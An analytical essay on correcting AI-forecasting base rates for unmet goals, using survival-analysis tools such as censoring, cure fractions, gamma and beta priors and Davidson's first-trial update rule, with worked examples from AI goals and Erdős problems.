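*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical check that divides the share of achievable cases still open at the end of follow-up by the share of all cases still open. A result below 5% suggests that follow-up was long enough. The paper applies the check to one arm of a leukaemia trial, with 261 patients and up to 7.3 years of follow-up, in which the event was death, relapse or failure of the first treatment. The fitted cure fraction was 32% and the ratio was 0.6%. When the same data were cut off at one year, the survival curve was still falling and a cure model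 would probably have been inappropriate.

For the ten AI goals, the mixture gives 13.5% divided by 57%, or 24%, so 40 years is too short. The result would fall below 5% only after 73 years, slightly longer than AI has existed as a field. This assumes that achievable goals take 20 years on average, and harder ones would need longer.

A flat stretch in the curve is not enough to show that the remaining goals are impossible. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging follow-up by eye can lead people to overestimate the cure fraction. Boag's data had almost no deaths after 90 months, but one patient died at just over 120. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also cite a study that analysed six cancer trials at two dates. The early estimates of average survival could differ substantially from the later ones, and in an unpredictable direction.

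A forecaster should therefore not estimate a cure fraction for AI goals from the dates alone. The estimate also needs outside support, such as a proof that a goal is impossible or clear evidence that nobody has a use for it any more. Without that support, it is better to try several cure fractions, including zero, and report how much the forecast changes.

### Goals that go quiet

Researchers seldom announce that they have given up on a goal, and registers of clinical trials have the same problem. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, lists an unfinished study's status as "unknown" if nobody has confirmed it within two years, according to the site's *Glossary Definition*. Data Lookout's *The One-Word Test for Abandoned Clinical Trials* (2026) compares two trials that were still listed as recruiting years after their planned completion dates. The first trial's record had 63 versions,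 the latest from July 2026. Only the second trial looked abandoned, because its record had not changed since June 2014.

For AI goals, a compiler can look for three signs of work:

- funding, such as a current grant or a team with paid staff
- publications that report an attempt at the goal, and not just mention it
- entries in a competition that tests for it

The absence of one sign of activity can mislead. The Winograd Schema Challenge had only one competition, in 2016, but researchers kept publishing scores and came close to human accuracy in 2019. Databases also have gaps, so a lack of recorded results may only mean that nobody entered them. A reasonable rule is to count a goal as dropped when all three signs have been absent for five years, and to check whether using three or ten years would change the result. Until then, the goal stays open.

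The drop date should be the date of the last sign of work, not the day the five years ran out. If a compiler used the later date for the ten goals, each dropped goal would have 15 years of exposure instead of ten, and the hazard would be 1/35 instead of 1/30.

The compiler should also check dropped goals as often as active ones, because a change in monitoring can distort the results. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a study of 48 transplant patients in which researchers monitored everyone actively for one year and relied on passive follow-up after that. The full data gave little visual evidence of a cure fraction, but the data from the first year alone supported one. People report regularly on funded AI projects, but the compiler may hear about a dropped goal only if somebody meets it.

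### Goals that come back

People sometimes resume goals they had dropped. The Hepatitis B Foundation's *Helpful Terminology* distinguishes suspended clinical trials, which may start again, from terminated ones, which will not. When an AI goal is dropped, nobody can be sure whether work on it will resume, so any goal recorded as dropped may need to be reopened.

A revived goal should keep its original posing date. Suppose researchers return to one of the five dropped goals in year 30 and meet it in year 35. The duration is 35 years, and they worked on the goal for 15 of them. Starting a new entry in year 30 would give a duration of five years and make the goal look easy.

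An estimate of the chance that anyone will meet a goal in a given calendar year should include the 20 idle years, along with the idle years of the four goals that researchers never resumed. That gives six achievements in 295 goal-years, or about 1/49. An estimate of the hazard per year of active work should leave out all idle years, which gives 6/155, or about 1/26. This second figure still assumes that researchers' reasons for stopping had nothing to do with difficulty.

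Counting the idle years only for the goal that came back is a mistake, because the result, 6/175 or about 1/29, is not the answer to either question. The compiler should also reopen an entry as soon as work resumes, because waiting to see whether the work succeeds would mean that the list included only successful revivals.

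## How should unmet goals enter a prior?

Once a compiler has decided how many years each goal was open, the simplest estimate of the hazard is again goals met divided by total goal-years. Unmet goals lower the estimate by adding goal-years.

Suppose a list has eight met goals, which took 280 years in total, and four unmet goals that have been open for 200 years in total. Counting only the met goals gives a hazard of 8/280, or 1/35 a year. Including the unmet goals lowers it to 8/480, or 1/60 a year.

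Rodríguez, in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function*, derives this estimate from the likelihood, which is the probability of the data for a given hazard h. A goal met after t years contributes h × exp(−ht), the chance of staying open for t years multiplied by the hazard at the end. A goal still open after t years contributes only exp(−ht). Multiplying the contributions of all twelve goals gives

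likelihood = h⁸ × exp(−480h)

which is largest when h is 8/480. As before, this assumes a constant hazard and no informative censoring.

Including unmet goals changes the estimated hazard but not its relative error. Rocke (2024), in *Basic Quantities and Models*, notes that the variance depends only on the estimated hazard and the number of exact durations, which here is the number of met goals. With eight met goals, the standard error is about 35% of the hazard, however many unmet goals the list includes. A hazard of 1/60, or 1.7% a year, therefore has a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 2.8%.

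### Unfinished runs of a computer program

Computer scientists have tested different ways of treating unfinished cases. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a system for the standard logic problem of finding out whether any combination of true and false values makes a formula true. Several existing programs, called solvers, can do this, but the fastest one varies from formula to formula. SATzilla predicts how long each solver would take and picks the one with the shortest predicted time.

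To make these predictions, the researchers needed records of past runs. Some runs finish in milliseconds and others take weeks, so they stopped any run that reached 1,200 seconds of processor time. A stopped run is right-censored, like an open AI goal. In earlier experiments, they compared three treatments of such runs: dropping them, treating them as finished at the cutoff, and modelling them as censored. The first two gave significantly worse predictions, and Xu and colleagues explain that both introduce bias.

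The same three treatments give very different mean durations for the twelve goals:

- Dropping the unmet goals gives 280/8, or 35 years.
- Treating them as if researchers had met them today gives 480/12, or 40 years.
- Treating them as censored gives 480/8, or 60 years.

Pretending that the open goals have just been met therefore makes up only a fifth of the difference.

Xu and colleagues handled the censored runs with a method that Josef Schmee and Gerald Hahn published in 1979, which improves a guess step by step. For the AI goals, it would start from the mean of 40 years. Under a constant hazard, each open goal should then take another 40 years on average, on top of its present age. The four open goals would take 200 + 4 × 40 = 360 years in total, which raises the mean for all twelve to 640/12, or 53.3 years. Repeating the step gives 57.8, then 59.3, and the result settles at 60, the same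 as the simple division. (SATzilla's version assumes a different distribution and takes account of the features of each formula.)

The comparison favours the censored model in one respect. Every solver had the same time limit, whereas researchers may drop AI goals because they are hard. Xu and colleagues also kept only the formulas that at least one solver finished within the limit, about 68% of the total. This was reasonable for choosing between solvers, but their models cannot show how long the hardest third would take.

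### Adding a prior to the list

A forecaster who already has a view of the hazard can combine it with the list. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, whose two parameters work like a number of successes, a, and a number of years, b. Its mean is a/b, and its density is proportional to

h^(a−1) × exp(−bh)

This prior has the same form as the likelihood, so multiplying the two adds their exponents. Each goal met adds one to a, and each year that any goal was open adds one to b. The National Academies' *Technical Details on Combining Information in Estimation* gives the same rule for equipment tests, with failures in place of goals met and miles in place of years.

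Let A and B be the updated values. The chance that researchers will meet a new goal of the same kind within t years is:

1 − (B / (B + t))^A

Suppose the prior is one success in 100 years. Adding the eight met goals makes it nine successes in 380 years, which gives a 21% chance of meeting a new goal within ten years. Also adding the unmet goals makes it nine successes in 580 years and lowers the chance to 14%.

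A year in the prior has the same weight as a year on the list. If the prior were one success in 300 years, adding only the eight met goals would give nine successes in 580 years, which leads to the same 14%. Adding the four unmet goals would lower it to 11%. With a list this short, a forecaster should try more than one prior.

The formula also assumes that the successes are evidence about how often researchers meet goals. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explain when a success provides no such evidence, using the example of pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. Wikipedia lists three, starting in the 2nd century. Someone who starts counting years from the earliest pandemic is certain to find one there, so that pandemic provides no evidence about the rate and should be left out of the count. Every success on a list of achievements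 was certain in the same way, because only goals that were met could be on it. The 21% figure still counts all eight successes as evidence.

### The exposures of the real goals

The same calculation can use the exposures of four real goals instead of the 200 invented years. The household robot has 62 years, counting from 1964, robust common sense has 67 and RoboCup has 29. The Fifth Generation project has 45 if a compiler records it as a single goal that has been open since 1981. The total is 203 goal-years, close to the invented 200.

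However, researchers have since met the project's four main capability goals, in about 124 goal-years, and some people would say that AI has common sense. The table keeps the eight invented met goals and the prior of one success in 100 years:

| Treatment of the real goals | Goals met | Goal-years | Hazard before the prior | Chance of a new goal within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 8 | 280 | 1/35 | 21% |
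| All four open | 8 | 483 | 1/60 | 14% |
| Fifth Generation's capability goals met | 12 | 562 | 1/47 | 18% |
| Common sense met as well | 13 | 559 | 1/43 | 19% |

Checking what happened to one project after it closed reverses about half the correction. Changing the household robot's start date from 1964 to 2006 has a much smaller effect, raising each of the last three chances by about one percentage point. The eight met goals are invented, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the percentages themselves.

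### Davidson's update rule

Davidson used a closely related method to estimate the chance of AGI. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n attempts have all failed, the chance of success on the next one is 1/(n + 2). If each year from the Dartmouth workshop to 2020 was a failed attempt, n is 64, the chance for the next year is 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%.

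The trouble is that the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability that the forecaster chooses. The complete method has four inputs:

- the first-trial probability
- the number of *virtual successes*, which determines how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate
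- the start date, before which failures count for nothing
- the definition of a trial, which is a calendar year in the basic version

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the number of virtual successes is v and there have been n failed trials, the chance of success on the next trial is:

1 / (N + n/v)

The formula comes from putting a beta distribution on the unknown yearly chance of success. The beta distribution plays the same role for separate attempts as the gamma does for continuous time. Botts explains in *Bayesian Statistics*, using equipment that either passes or fails a test, that each success adds one to one of the distribution's parameters and each failure adds one to the other. The prior therefore acts like the results of earlier tests, and a prior that represents more tests is harder to shift. Davidson's usual prior is like having already seen one success and N − 1 failures.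 The number of years until success then follows a *beta-geometric* distribution.

With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the next k years simplifies to:

k / (N + n + k − 1)

In 2020, with 16 years left until 2036, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gave a 16/179, or 8.9%, chance of AGI by 2036, and 1/300 gave 16/379, or 4.2%. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, n is 70 and k is 10, so the chances fall to 10/179, or 5.6%, and 10/379, or 2.6%. The denominators stay the same because each passing year moves from k to n. Under this rule, the chance of AGI by a fixed date therefore falls by the same amount each year that passes without AGI.

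Under a gamma prior of one success in 100 years, a goal unmet for 64 years has a 16/180 chance of being met in the next 16, which also rounds to 8.9%.

### How firmly to hold the first estimate

Davidson preferred between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, after comparing how far a century of failure would lower a first-trial probability of 1/100 under each choice. With 0.1 virtual successes, the estimate would fall to 1/1,100, which seemed too drastic. With ten, it would fall only to 1/110, even though a century without success should somewhat surprise someone who expected a 1% chance each year. With one, it would fall to 1/200.

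The number of virtual successes affects how much a correction for survivorship bias matters. With ten virtual successes, reducing the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/300 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036, estimated from 2020, from 14% to 5.1%. With 0.1 virtual successes, the same reduction lowers the chance only from 2.0% to 1.6%, because the failures since 1956 already outweigh the initial estimate.

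It also affects how a forecaster should use a list of other goals. The invented list produced nine successes in 580 years, a hazard of about 1/64 per year. Applying that distribution directly to AGI would count it as nine virtual successes. The 70 years that AGI has been an open goal would then reduce the hazard only to 1/72, and the chance of AGI within ten years would be 13%. If the list set the same starting hazard but counted as just one virtual success, the 70 years would reduce the hazard to 1/134, and the ten-year chance would be 7%.

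The 7% is more sensible than the 13% because AI goals differ greatly in difficulty. Hazards ranged from 0.4% to 5.3% a year across the lists of conjectures, predictions and survey tasks, and Davidson recommends fewer virtual successes when cases in a reference class vary widely. The 13% would be right if every AI goal had the same hazard and only its value were uncertain. A longer list makes the average hazard more certain without making AGI more typical of the goals on it.

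### What the threefold cut assumes

Davidson's threefold cut, from 1/100 to 1/300, allows for the failures missing from a list of ten or so successes, which took 78 years on average. The successes in *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* include:

- from the first quantum discoveries to the standard model of particle physics: 1895 to 1970
- from not knowing about the strong nuclear force to the atom bomb: 1930 to 1945
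- from medicinal folklore to most of today's classes of antibiotics: 1900 to 1962
- from the first solar panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity: 1881 to 2017

Suppose there are U unmet efforts for every success and all efforts lasted equally long. Adding the unmet efforts multiplies the exposure by 1 + U and leaves the number of successes unchanged, so the estimated hazard falls by a factor of 1 + U. A threefold cut therefore implies two unmet efforts for each success, or about 20 for Davidson's ten successes.

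The table shows other ratios, starting from 1/100 and using one virtual success and calendar-year trials. The last column assumes that nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026.

| Unmet efforts per success | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 1/200 | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
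| 4 | 1/500 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Cutting the first-trial probability threefold, from 1/100 to 1/300, only roughly halves the chance of AGI because the failures since 1956 lower the higher estimate by more. By 2020 the yearly chances were 1/164 and 1/364, a ratio of 2.2. Davidson thought a first-trial probability below 1/3,000 would be difficult to justify. Lowering the probability from 1/100 to 1/3,000 would take 29 unmet efforts of equal length for each success.

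A factor of three is consistent with the lists that include unmet goals. Adding the open conjectures multiplied the average time by two to three, and adding the unmet tasks from the 2016 survey multiplied it by about 3.4. This is only modest support for a factor of three, because neither list is much like Davidson's broad technologies.

### Is the bias smaller than that?

Davidson gives two reasons to expect AGI to be more like the successes, sustained effort and expert opinion. By those criteria, a failed effort belongs in the comparison only if a serious field sustained it and its experts thought it could succeed.

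Requiring sustained effort would exclude many failures and shorten others. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* defines a trial as a year of sustained research, so an effort stops adding failed trials once researchers abandon it. If successes took 78 years and failed efforts typically lasted ten, it would take about 16 failures per success to justify a threefold cut, instead of two. This is a strong reason to think that short-lived failures matter little, but it holds only if researchers who gave up would have done about as well as the others had they continued.

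Long-running efforts such as robust common sense, household robots and robot football still meet the requirement, and they add many years of exposure. Expert opinion is also weaker evidence than it seems, since experts had considered the Fifth Generation's translation and speech targets easy, yet they took 16 to 42 years to meet.

If the tests ruled out half of the missing efforts, one missing effort would remain for each success. The cut would then be twofold, and the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, would be 5.7% instead of 4.2%. I think a twofold to threefold cut is reasonable for this list, but it could be larger because nobody has counted the failed efforts.

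*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* also gives reasons for caution other than missing failures. AGI may be unusually ambitious even compared with the goals on the list. It might require thousands of specialised systems and several separate breakthroughs, and research fields may be worse at reaching goals set in advance than at exploring freely. Dividing 1/100 by three already gives 1/300, which seems to leave no separate reduction for these other reasons. Someone who takes them seriously could therefore make a smaller cut for survivorship bias and still end up near 1/300.

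### Counting AGI's own years once

AGI is itself an unmet goal, and a forecaster can account for its 70 years without success in one of two ways. The forecaster can include AGI in the list of goals, so that those years lower the estimated hazard for the whole group, or can use only the other goals to set a first-trial probability and then update on the 70 years. Doing both would count the same evidence twice.

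The effect is largest for short lists. Chess and Go took 95 years in total, which gives an annual hazard of 2/95, or 1/47.5. Using that as the first-trial probability, with one virtual success, and then updating on the 70 years AGI has been an open goal gives about an 8% chance of AGI in the next ten years. If the list also included AGI as an open goal, the hazard before the update would be 2/165, or 1/82.5. The update would then count the same 70 years a second time, and the chance would fall to about 6%.

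Davidson avoids this by defining the first-trial probability as a judgement about AGI's difficulty made before considering the failure to build it. Anyone compiling a reference class for Davidson's rule should likewise leave AGI out of it.

The error can also enter through goals that are part of AGI. AGI would need robust common sense, so it was certain to remain unmet as long as common sense was unmet. The years without common sense and the years without AGI are therefore not independent failures. The cleanest solution is to set the first-trial probability from goals that AGI does not require, such as football-playing robots and older technologies, and to use common sense as evidence about how close AI is to AGI. If the compiler keeps common sense in the reference class, it would be sensible to also calculate the estimate without it and report both.

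The adjustment for missing failures can include AGI in the same way. Someone who lowers the first-trial probability because "AI has a long history of disappointment" may be thinking mostly of the failure to build human-level AI, which the update rule already accounts for.

### Was there a first trial?

Some critics argue that the idea of a first-trial probability is confused because inventions do not have a constant chance of success each year. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however many people had tried. By the early 19th century, inventors could make crude electric lights, and by the late 19th century many had working designs. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials in his search for a filament. That search may have resembled a series of equal trials, but it was only the last stage of a much longer effort. Similarly, the chance that somebody would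 build AGI in 1957 was practically zero, so it makes little sense to call it 1%.

This is right about the literal meaning of the term. However, with one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N also means a 50% chance of success within N − 1 years. A forecaster can therefore choose N based on their estimate of the median time to AGI, without believing that anybody could have built it in the first year. The remaining question is whether assuming a constant annual chance distorts later estimates.

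Davidson tested this with models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of AGI in those models starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. With inputs chosen to give the same chance of success within 100 years as the simple rule, their yearly chances came within a factor of two of the rule's after a few decades. This happens because the number of remaining steps is uncertain in the models, and after enough time it could be only one. The result answers much of the objection for a forecaster who has no idea how far AI has come, but it does not help one who does. Davidson also acknowledged trying only a few such models.

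The start date raises a similar problem, because people wanted to automate their work long before computers existed. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a failed trial gives about a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036, whatever the first-trial probability. But technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times than it does today. When Davidson weighted each year by an estimate of its technological progress, the thousands of years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern ones. This raised the chance to 5.0% for a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 3.1% for 1/300. The start date matters less when the first-trial probability is lower, because each failure then changes the estimate less. With 1/300, moving the start to 2000 raises the chance only from 3.1% to 4.8%.

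The answer from Laplace's rule also depends on the length of a trial, though it should not. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also have none. The other uses ten one-year trials and gets 11/21. As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. The seismologists disagree because giving each trial a 50% chance of an earthquake makes one within a decade far more likely if a trial lasts a year.

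The gamma prior avoids this because the forecaster states it per year of exposure rather than per trial. Davidson's rule avoids it if the forecaster lowers the first-trial probability for shorter trials. Sevilla and Erdil also propose a rule that needs no reference class. After T years without success, it puts the chance of success in the next t years at t/(T + t), which would give AGI a 12.5% chance in the ten years after 2026. But they warn that this rule is too aggressive when there is good reason to expect success to take a long time, and that a prior informed by other evidence is better in that case.

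### How much depends on the reference class

Epoch AI's more general criticism is that the framework leans very heavily on the first-trial probability, and so on a subjective choice of reference classes. Davidson largely agrees, calling all the arguments for particular values fairly weak. The four classes in the report give:

| Reference class | First-trial probability |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build | 1/300 to 1/50 |
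| Important technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Missing failures affect these classes differently. Only the figures for ambitious technologies come from a list of successes. The conjectures come from AI Impacts' study, which included open ones, so the 1/170 figure already accounts for the unsolved conjectures on its list. That figure implies a 6.4% chance, as of 2020, of AGI by 2036. Davidson considered the conjecture data the best of the four classes, but the least relevant to AGI.

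The limits for technologies of 2020 rest on a different argument. Researchers are trying to build many transformative technologies, and if each had a high chance of success every year, we should expect several within a decade, which seems implausible. The limit of 1/130 similarly comes from how rarely technology has transformed society. Neither argument uses the durations of past successes, and both suggest that 1/50 is too high even if we ignore survivorship bias.

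The missing failures could matter far more with a different reference class. For example, reviewers suggested to Davidson a class of very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, predicting the future, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have clearly achieved only the last of these six, which makes five failures per success, and most of the failures have been open for far longer than any technology on Davidson's list. A threefold cut would be much too small for this class. But few scientists have thought that teleportation or seeing the future was feasible, so the class is probably a poor comparison for AGI.

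In a January 2023 review of models that forecast advanced AI, Epoch AI asked eight of its staff to weight five models by how much they trusted them. Davidson's model received an average weight of 0.28, the highest for any model that relies on broad historical patterns. Individual weights for it ranged from 0.08 to 0.50, so the staff disagreed widely about how useful such patterns are. Ajeya Cotra's model, which compares the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the brain or evolution used, received the highest average weight overall, 0.50. Its median date was 2052, while Davidson's was after 2100.

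Davidson's median is so late partly because the update rule gives a lot of weight to very long waits. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the rule leaves a 10% chance that AGI takes more than about 2,700 years of effort. Epoch AI interprets such long tails as futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Davidson's final estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. It included an initial 10% weight on AGI being impossible, which works like a cure fraction. The estimate was higher than the basic 4% mainly because it also used trials measured by research effort and computing power.

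None of these choices uses evidence about what AI can already do. Davidson warned in 2021 that this probably made the near-term estimates too high, because AI systems then were not nearly as capable as AGI. By late 2026, the omission may well make them too low. AI has since done many of the tasks in the 2016 survey and met several of the Fifth Generation's old targets, but the rule would give the same 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036 if AI had done none of this.

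## Could the correction go too far?

Adding unmet goals to a list can lower the base rate too much. The person compiling the list may forget easy goals that researchers met long ago, or remember some open goals only because they are hard. The years of exposure may include years when hardly anyone worked on a goal, and several open goals may have depended on the same advance.

### Forgotten successes

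People tend to stop thinking of a task as AI once computers do it routinely. Few would now list reading printed addresses or planning a driving route among AI's achievements, though AI researchers worked on both. A list of AI goals compiled from memory will probably leave out achieved goals like these and include unmet ones, such as the household robot.

Overlooking a goal that was met can affect the estimate more than overlooking one that wasn't. In the earlier example, eight goals were met in a total of 280 years and four had been open for a total of 200, so including the open goals lowered the hazard from 1/35 to 1/60. Suppose the compiler had also overlooked some goals that took five years each. Each of these would add a full success but only five years of exposure. Adding two would raise the hazard to 10/490, or 1/49, and adding seven would raise it to 15/515, or about 1/34, which cancels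 the whole correction.

Not all of these goals belong on the list. A goal that experts expected to take two years is weak evidence about AGI, so whoever compiles the list could reasonably set a minimum difficulty. They would have to judge difficulty by what people thought when they posed the goal, and apply the same rule to met and unmet goals. Those judgements are unreliable, as the Fifth Generation's translation target showed, so it is safer to use a list written in advance, such as the 2016 survey tasks, which include easy goals and had the highest hazard of any list examined.

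A list can also count goals as open when they have already been met. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that an undergraduate posted an AI proof of Problem 333 in December 2025 and learned within hours that Erdős had resolved it in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported checking 700 problems marked as open and finding old solutions to nine. That is 1.3%, so this error is probably small, although the team may have missed others.

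### Goals that are famous for being hard

Bergal warned that especially hard conjectures may be more notable. Estimates based on notable goals could then be much too long. Suppose every goal has a constant hazard of 5% a year, so the true mean is 20 years, and a goal becomes famous only if it is still open after 20 years. About 37% of goals last that long, and they take another 20 years on average. The famous goals therefore have a mean duration of 40 years, twice the true figure.

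Fixing this requires counting each goal's exposure only from when it became famous, not just including famous goals that are still open. The list could not have included a goal that researchers met before it became famous. Epidemiologists call this method *delayed entry*. In the example, it brings the mean back to 20 years, but it is even harder to determine when a goal became famous than when it was posed.

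Bloom's website offers a rough check, because it includes many obscure problems. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, before AI had solved many of the problems, 111 changed from open to solved. The site listed nearly 1,000 problems by the end of that period. Even if all of them had been open throughout, about seven per hundred would have changed each year, over ten times the rate for the conjectures on Wikipedia. The true difference is smaller, because some of the changes only recorded proofs that were years old and the site drew attention to the problems.

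This bias matters less for AGI than for a typical new goal. AGI is also a famous goal that has stayed open for decades, so other famous, long-open goals may be the right comparison.

### Years with little work

A goal can be open for decades while almost nobody works on it. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that mathematicians had forgotten many of the Erdős problems that AI solved, and that the solutions were often straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Counting every year since Erdős posed such a problem greatly overstates how hard people had tried to solve it.

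Davidson allowed for this with two alternatives to counting calendar years as trials. In these, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. Davidson gives these chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
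| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The estimates rise because Davidson expected effort to grow unusually fast. The number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year. If total effort grew at that rate from 2020 to 2036, it would increase by 1% about 168 times. At 4% a year, the average growth of American research and development over the previous 80 years, it would increase by 1% only 63 times.

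Counting researcher-years doubles the central estimate, which is about enough to cancel the threefold cut for missing failures. The 15% estimate based on computing power is less clear evidence about effort, because a later start date also raises the chance of AGI, and Davidson gave half the weight in that estimate to a start date when the computation needed to run a human brain first became affordable.

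Measuring effort can also support pessimism. If effort grows by 11% a year, about 65% of all the work on a 60-year-old goal took place in the last ten years. If each researcher-year counts equally, the failure to meet the goal in that decade counts for more than the failure in the previous fifty years. Davidson used percentage increases instead, because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI will take. On that scale, the last decade counts for only about one and a half doublings.

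A compiler who weights exposure by effort should do so for met goals as well as open ones. Otherwise, years with little work would be discounted for open goals but counted in full for goals that were later met.

### One advance, many goals

Suppose that ten goals all depend on the same advance, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. If none of the goals has been met after 30 years, a compiler would count 300 goal-years without a success. If the goals were independent, a 2% annual chance would produce that result only 0.25% of the time, so a compiler who assumed independence would conclude that the annual chance was far below 2%. Because the goals all depend on one advance, the probability of no successes is actually 55%, and the record provides only 30 years of evidence.

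The household robot, robust common sense and RoboCup may partly share an obstacle, since all three require a machine to understand what it sees. Their exposures of 62, 67 and 29 years add up to 158 goal-years. If all three depended on exactly the same advance, they would count for only 67, the length of the longest. Adding 158 goal-years to the eight invented successes gives a hazard of 1/55, and adding 67 gives 1/43. The right figure is probably between the two, because the goals also have separate requirements, such as the strong, durable legs that a robot footballer needs and a commonsense reasoner does not.

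Shared advances can make the record look too good as well as too bad. Within days of the unit distance result in May 2026, mathematicians applied related techniques to other problems, and a group including Bloom disproved one version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. Counting each of these as a separate success would overstate how often breakthroughs happen.

### The conjectures of 2026

Bergal reports a half-life of 117 years, which implies that mathematicians should settle about 0.6 conjectures a year for every hundred that are open. In 2026, mathematicians and companies used AI to settle at least three that had been open for 80 years or more. The last column shows the chance that a conjecture would stay open that long at this constant rate.

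| Conjecture | Posed | Outcome in 2026 | Years open | Chance of staying open that long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's Problem 1 | 1931 | Disproved | 95 | 57% |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | Disproved | 87 | 60% |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | Disproved | 80 | 62% |

Adamczewski and Bloom note that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented the Jacobian counterexample in July and credited its discovery to work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a certain measure of a polynomial map is a non-zero constant, the map never sends two points to the same place. Fortune reports that in the counterexample the measure is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three points to the same place.

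None of these ages is surprising under a constant hazard. Whether it is surprising that all three conjectures were settled in one year depends on how many comparable conjectures were open, and nobody listed them beforehand. If there were a hundred, the chance of settling three or more in a year would be about 2%, but if there were about 500, three a year would be the expected number.

The table is another list of survivors. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's warning about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call such results a numerator without a denominator. A few tests do provide denominators:

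| Test in 2026 | Open problems tried | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, repeated attempts | 68 | 5 |

The 353 entries in May were formal statements, some covering only part of a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom judge that the nine successes clearly resolved four complete problems.

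Their own test is the most useful, because Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in advance as the hardest and most interesting of the 652 still open. Each model worked alone, with a budget of $300 per conjecture, and had to produce a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four slightly older models resolved none. GPT-6 Astra resolved five, including Problem 1, when given larger budgets and more attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000.

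At 0.6% a year, we would expect 0.4 resolutions from 68 conjectures in a year, and the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 16,000. That is strong evidence that the hazard for conjectures has risen, even allowing for some dependence between them. AI still fails to solve many famous problems, including the other 63 conjectures.

### A fair test for acceleration

A list of successes alone makes progress falsely appear to accelerate. The valid test is to divide the record into periods and calculate the number of successes per goal-year (one goal open for one year) in each, including goals that are still open. If the periods were split at 2012, a goal posed in 1990 and met in 2020 would add 22 goal-years to the first period, and eight goal-years and one success to the second.

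Suppose a list has four successes in 400 goal-years before 2012 and six in 60 goal-years since. The pooled hazard is 10/460, or 1/46 per year, but the recent hazard is 1/10. A new goal has a 20% chance of being met within ten years at the pooled rate and a 63% chance at the recent rate.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference. If the hazard had never changed, each success would have had a 60/460 chance of falling in the recent period, and the probability of six or more out of ten doing so is about 0.06%. But if the six recent successes came from only two advances, there would be six independent events instead of ten, and the probability of two or more falling in the recent period would be 18%. The test therefore requires counting advances as well as goals.

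The real goals discussed so far show a similar pattern. The table covers chess, Go, the four capability goals of the Fifth Generation project, the household robot, RoboCup and robust common sense. It dates the household robot goal from 1964 and the translation success to 2020, and treats common sense as open.

| Period | Goals met | Goal-years | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | 3 | 313 | 1/104 |
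| 2012 to 2026 | 3 | 64 | 1/21 |

The hazard is five times as high in the later period, but with only six successes, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time by chance. Large language models also produced one of the three recent successes and much of another. The list is also a biased sample, since it includes chess and Go because researchers met those goals, and the household robot because nobody has met that one. Still, this record does not support the assumption that the hazard has stayed constant.

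Someone who picks 2012 as the dividing date after looking at the successes can make chance variation look like a trend. If the recent goals are mostly benchmarks that researchers designed to be within reach, the hazard will rise even if AI research is no more productive.

### How much weight the prior keeps

The Millennium Prize Problems show how direct evidence can outweigh a base rate. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving these seven mathematical problems in 2000. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland estimates that the problems had been around for about 100 years on average, and only one had been solved. One success in roughly 700 problem-years gives about a 4% chance that anyone will solve one of the other six within five years.

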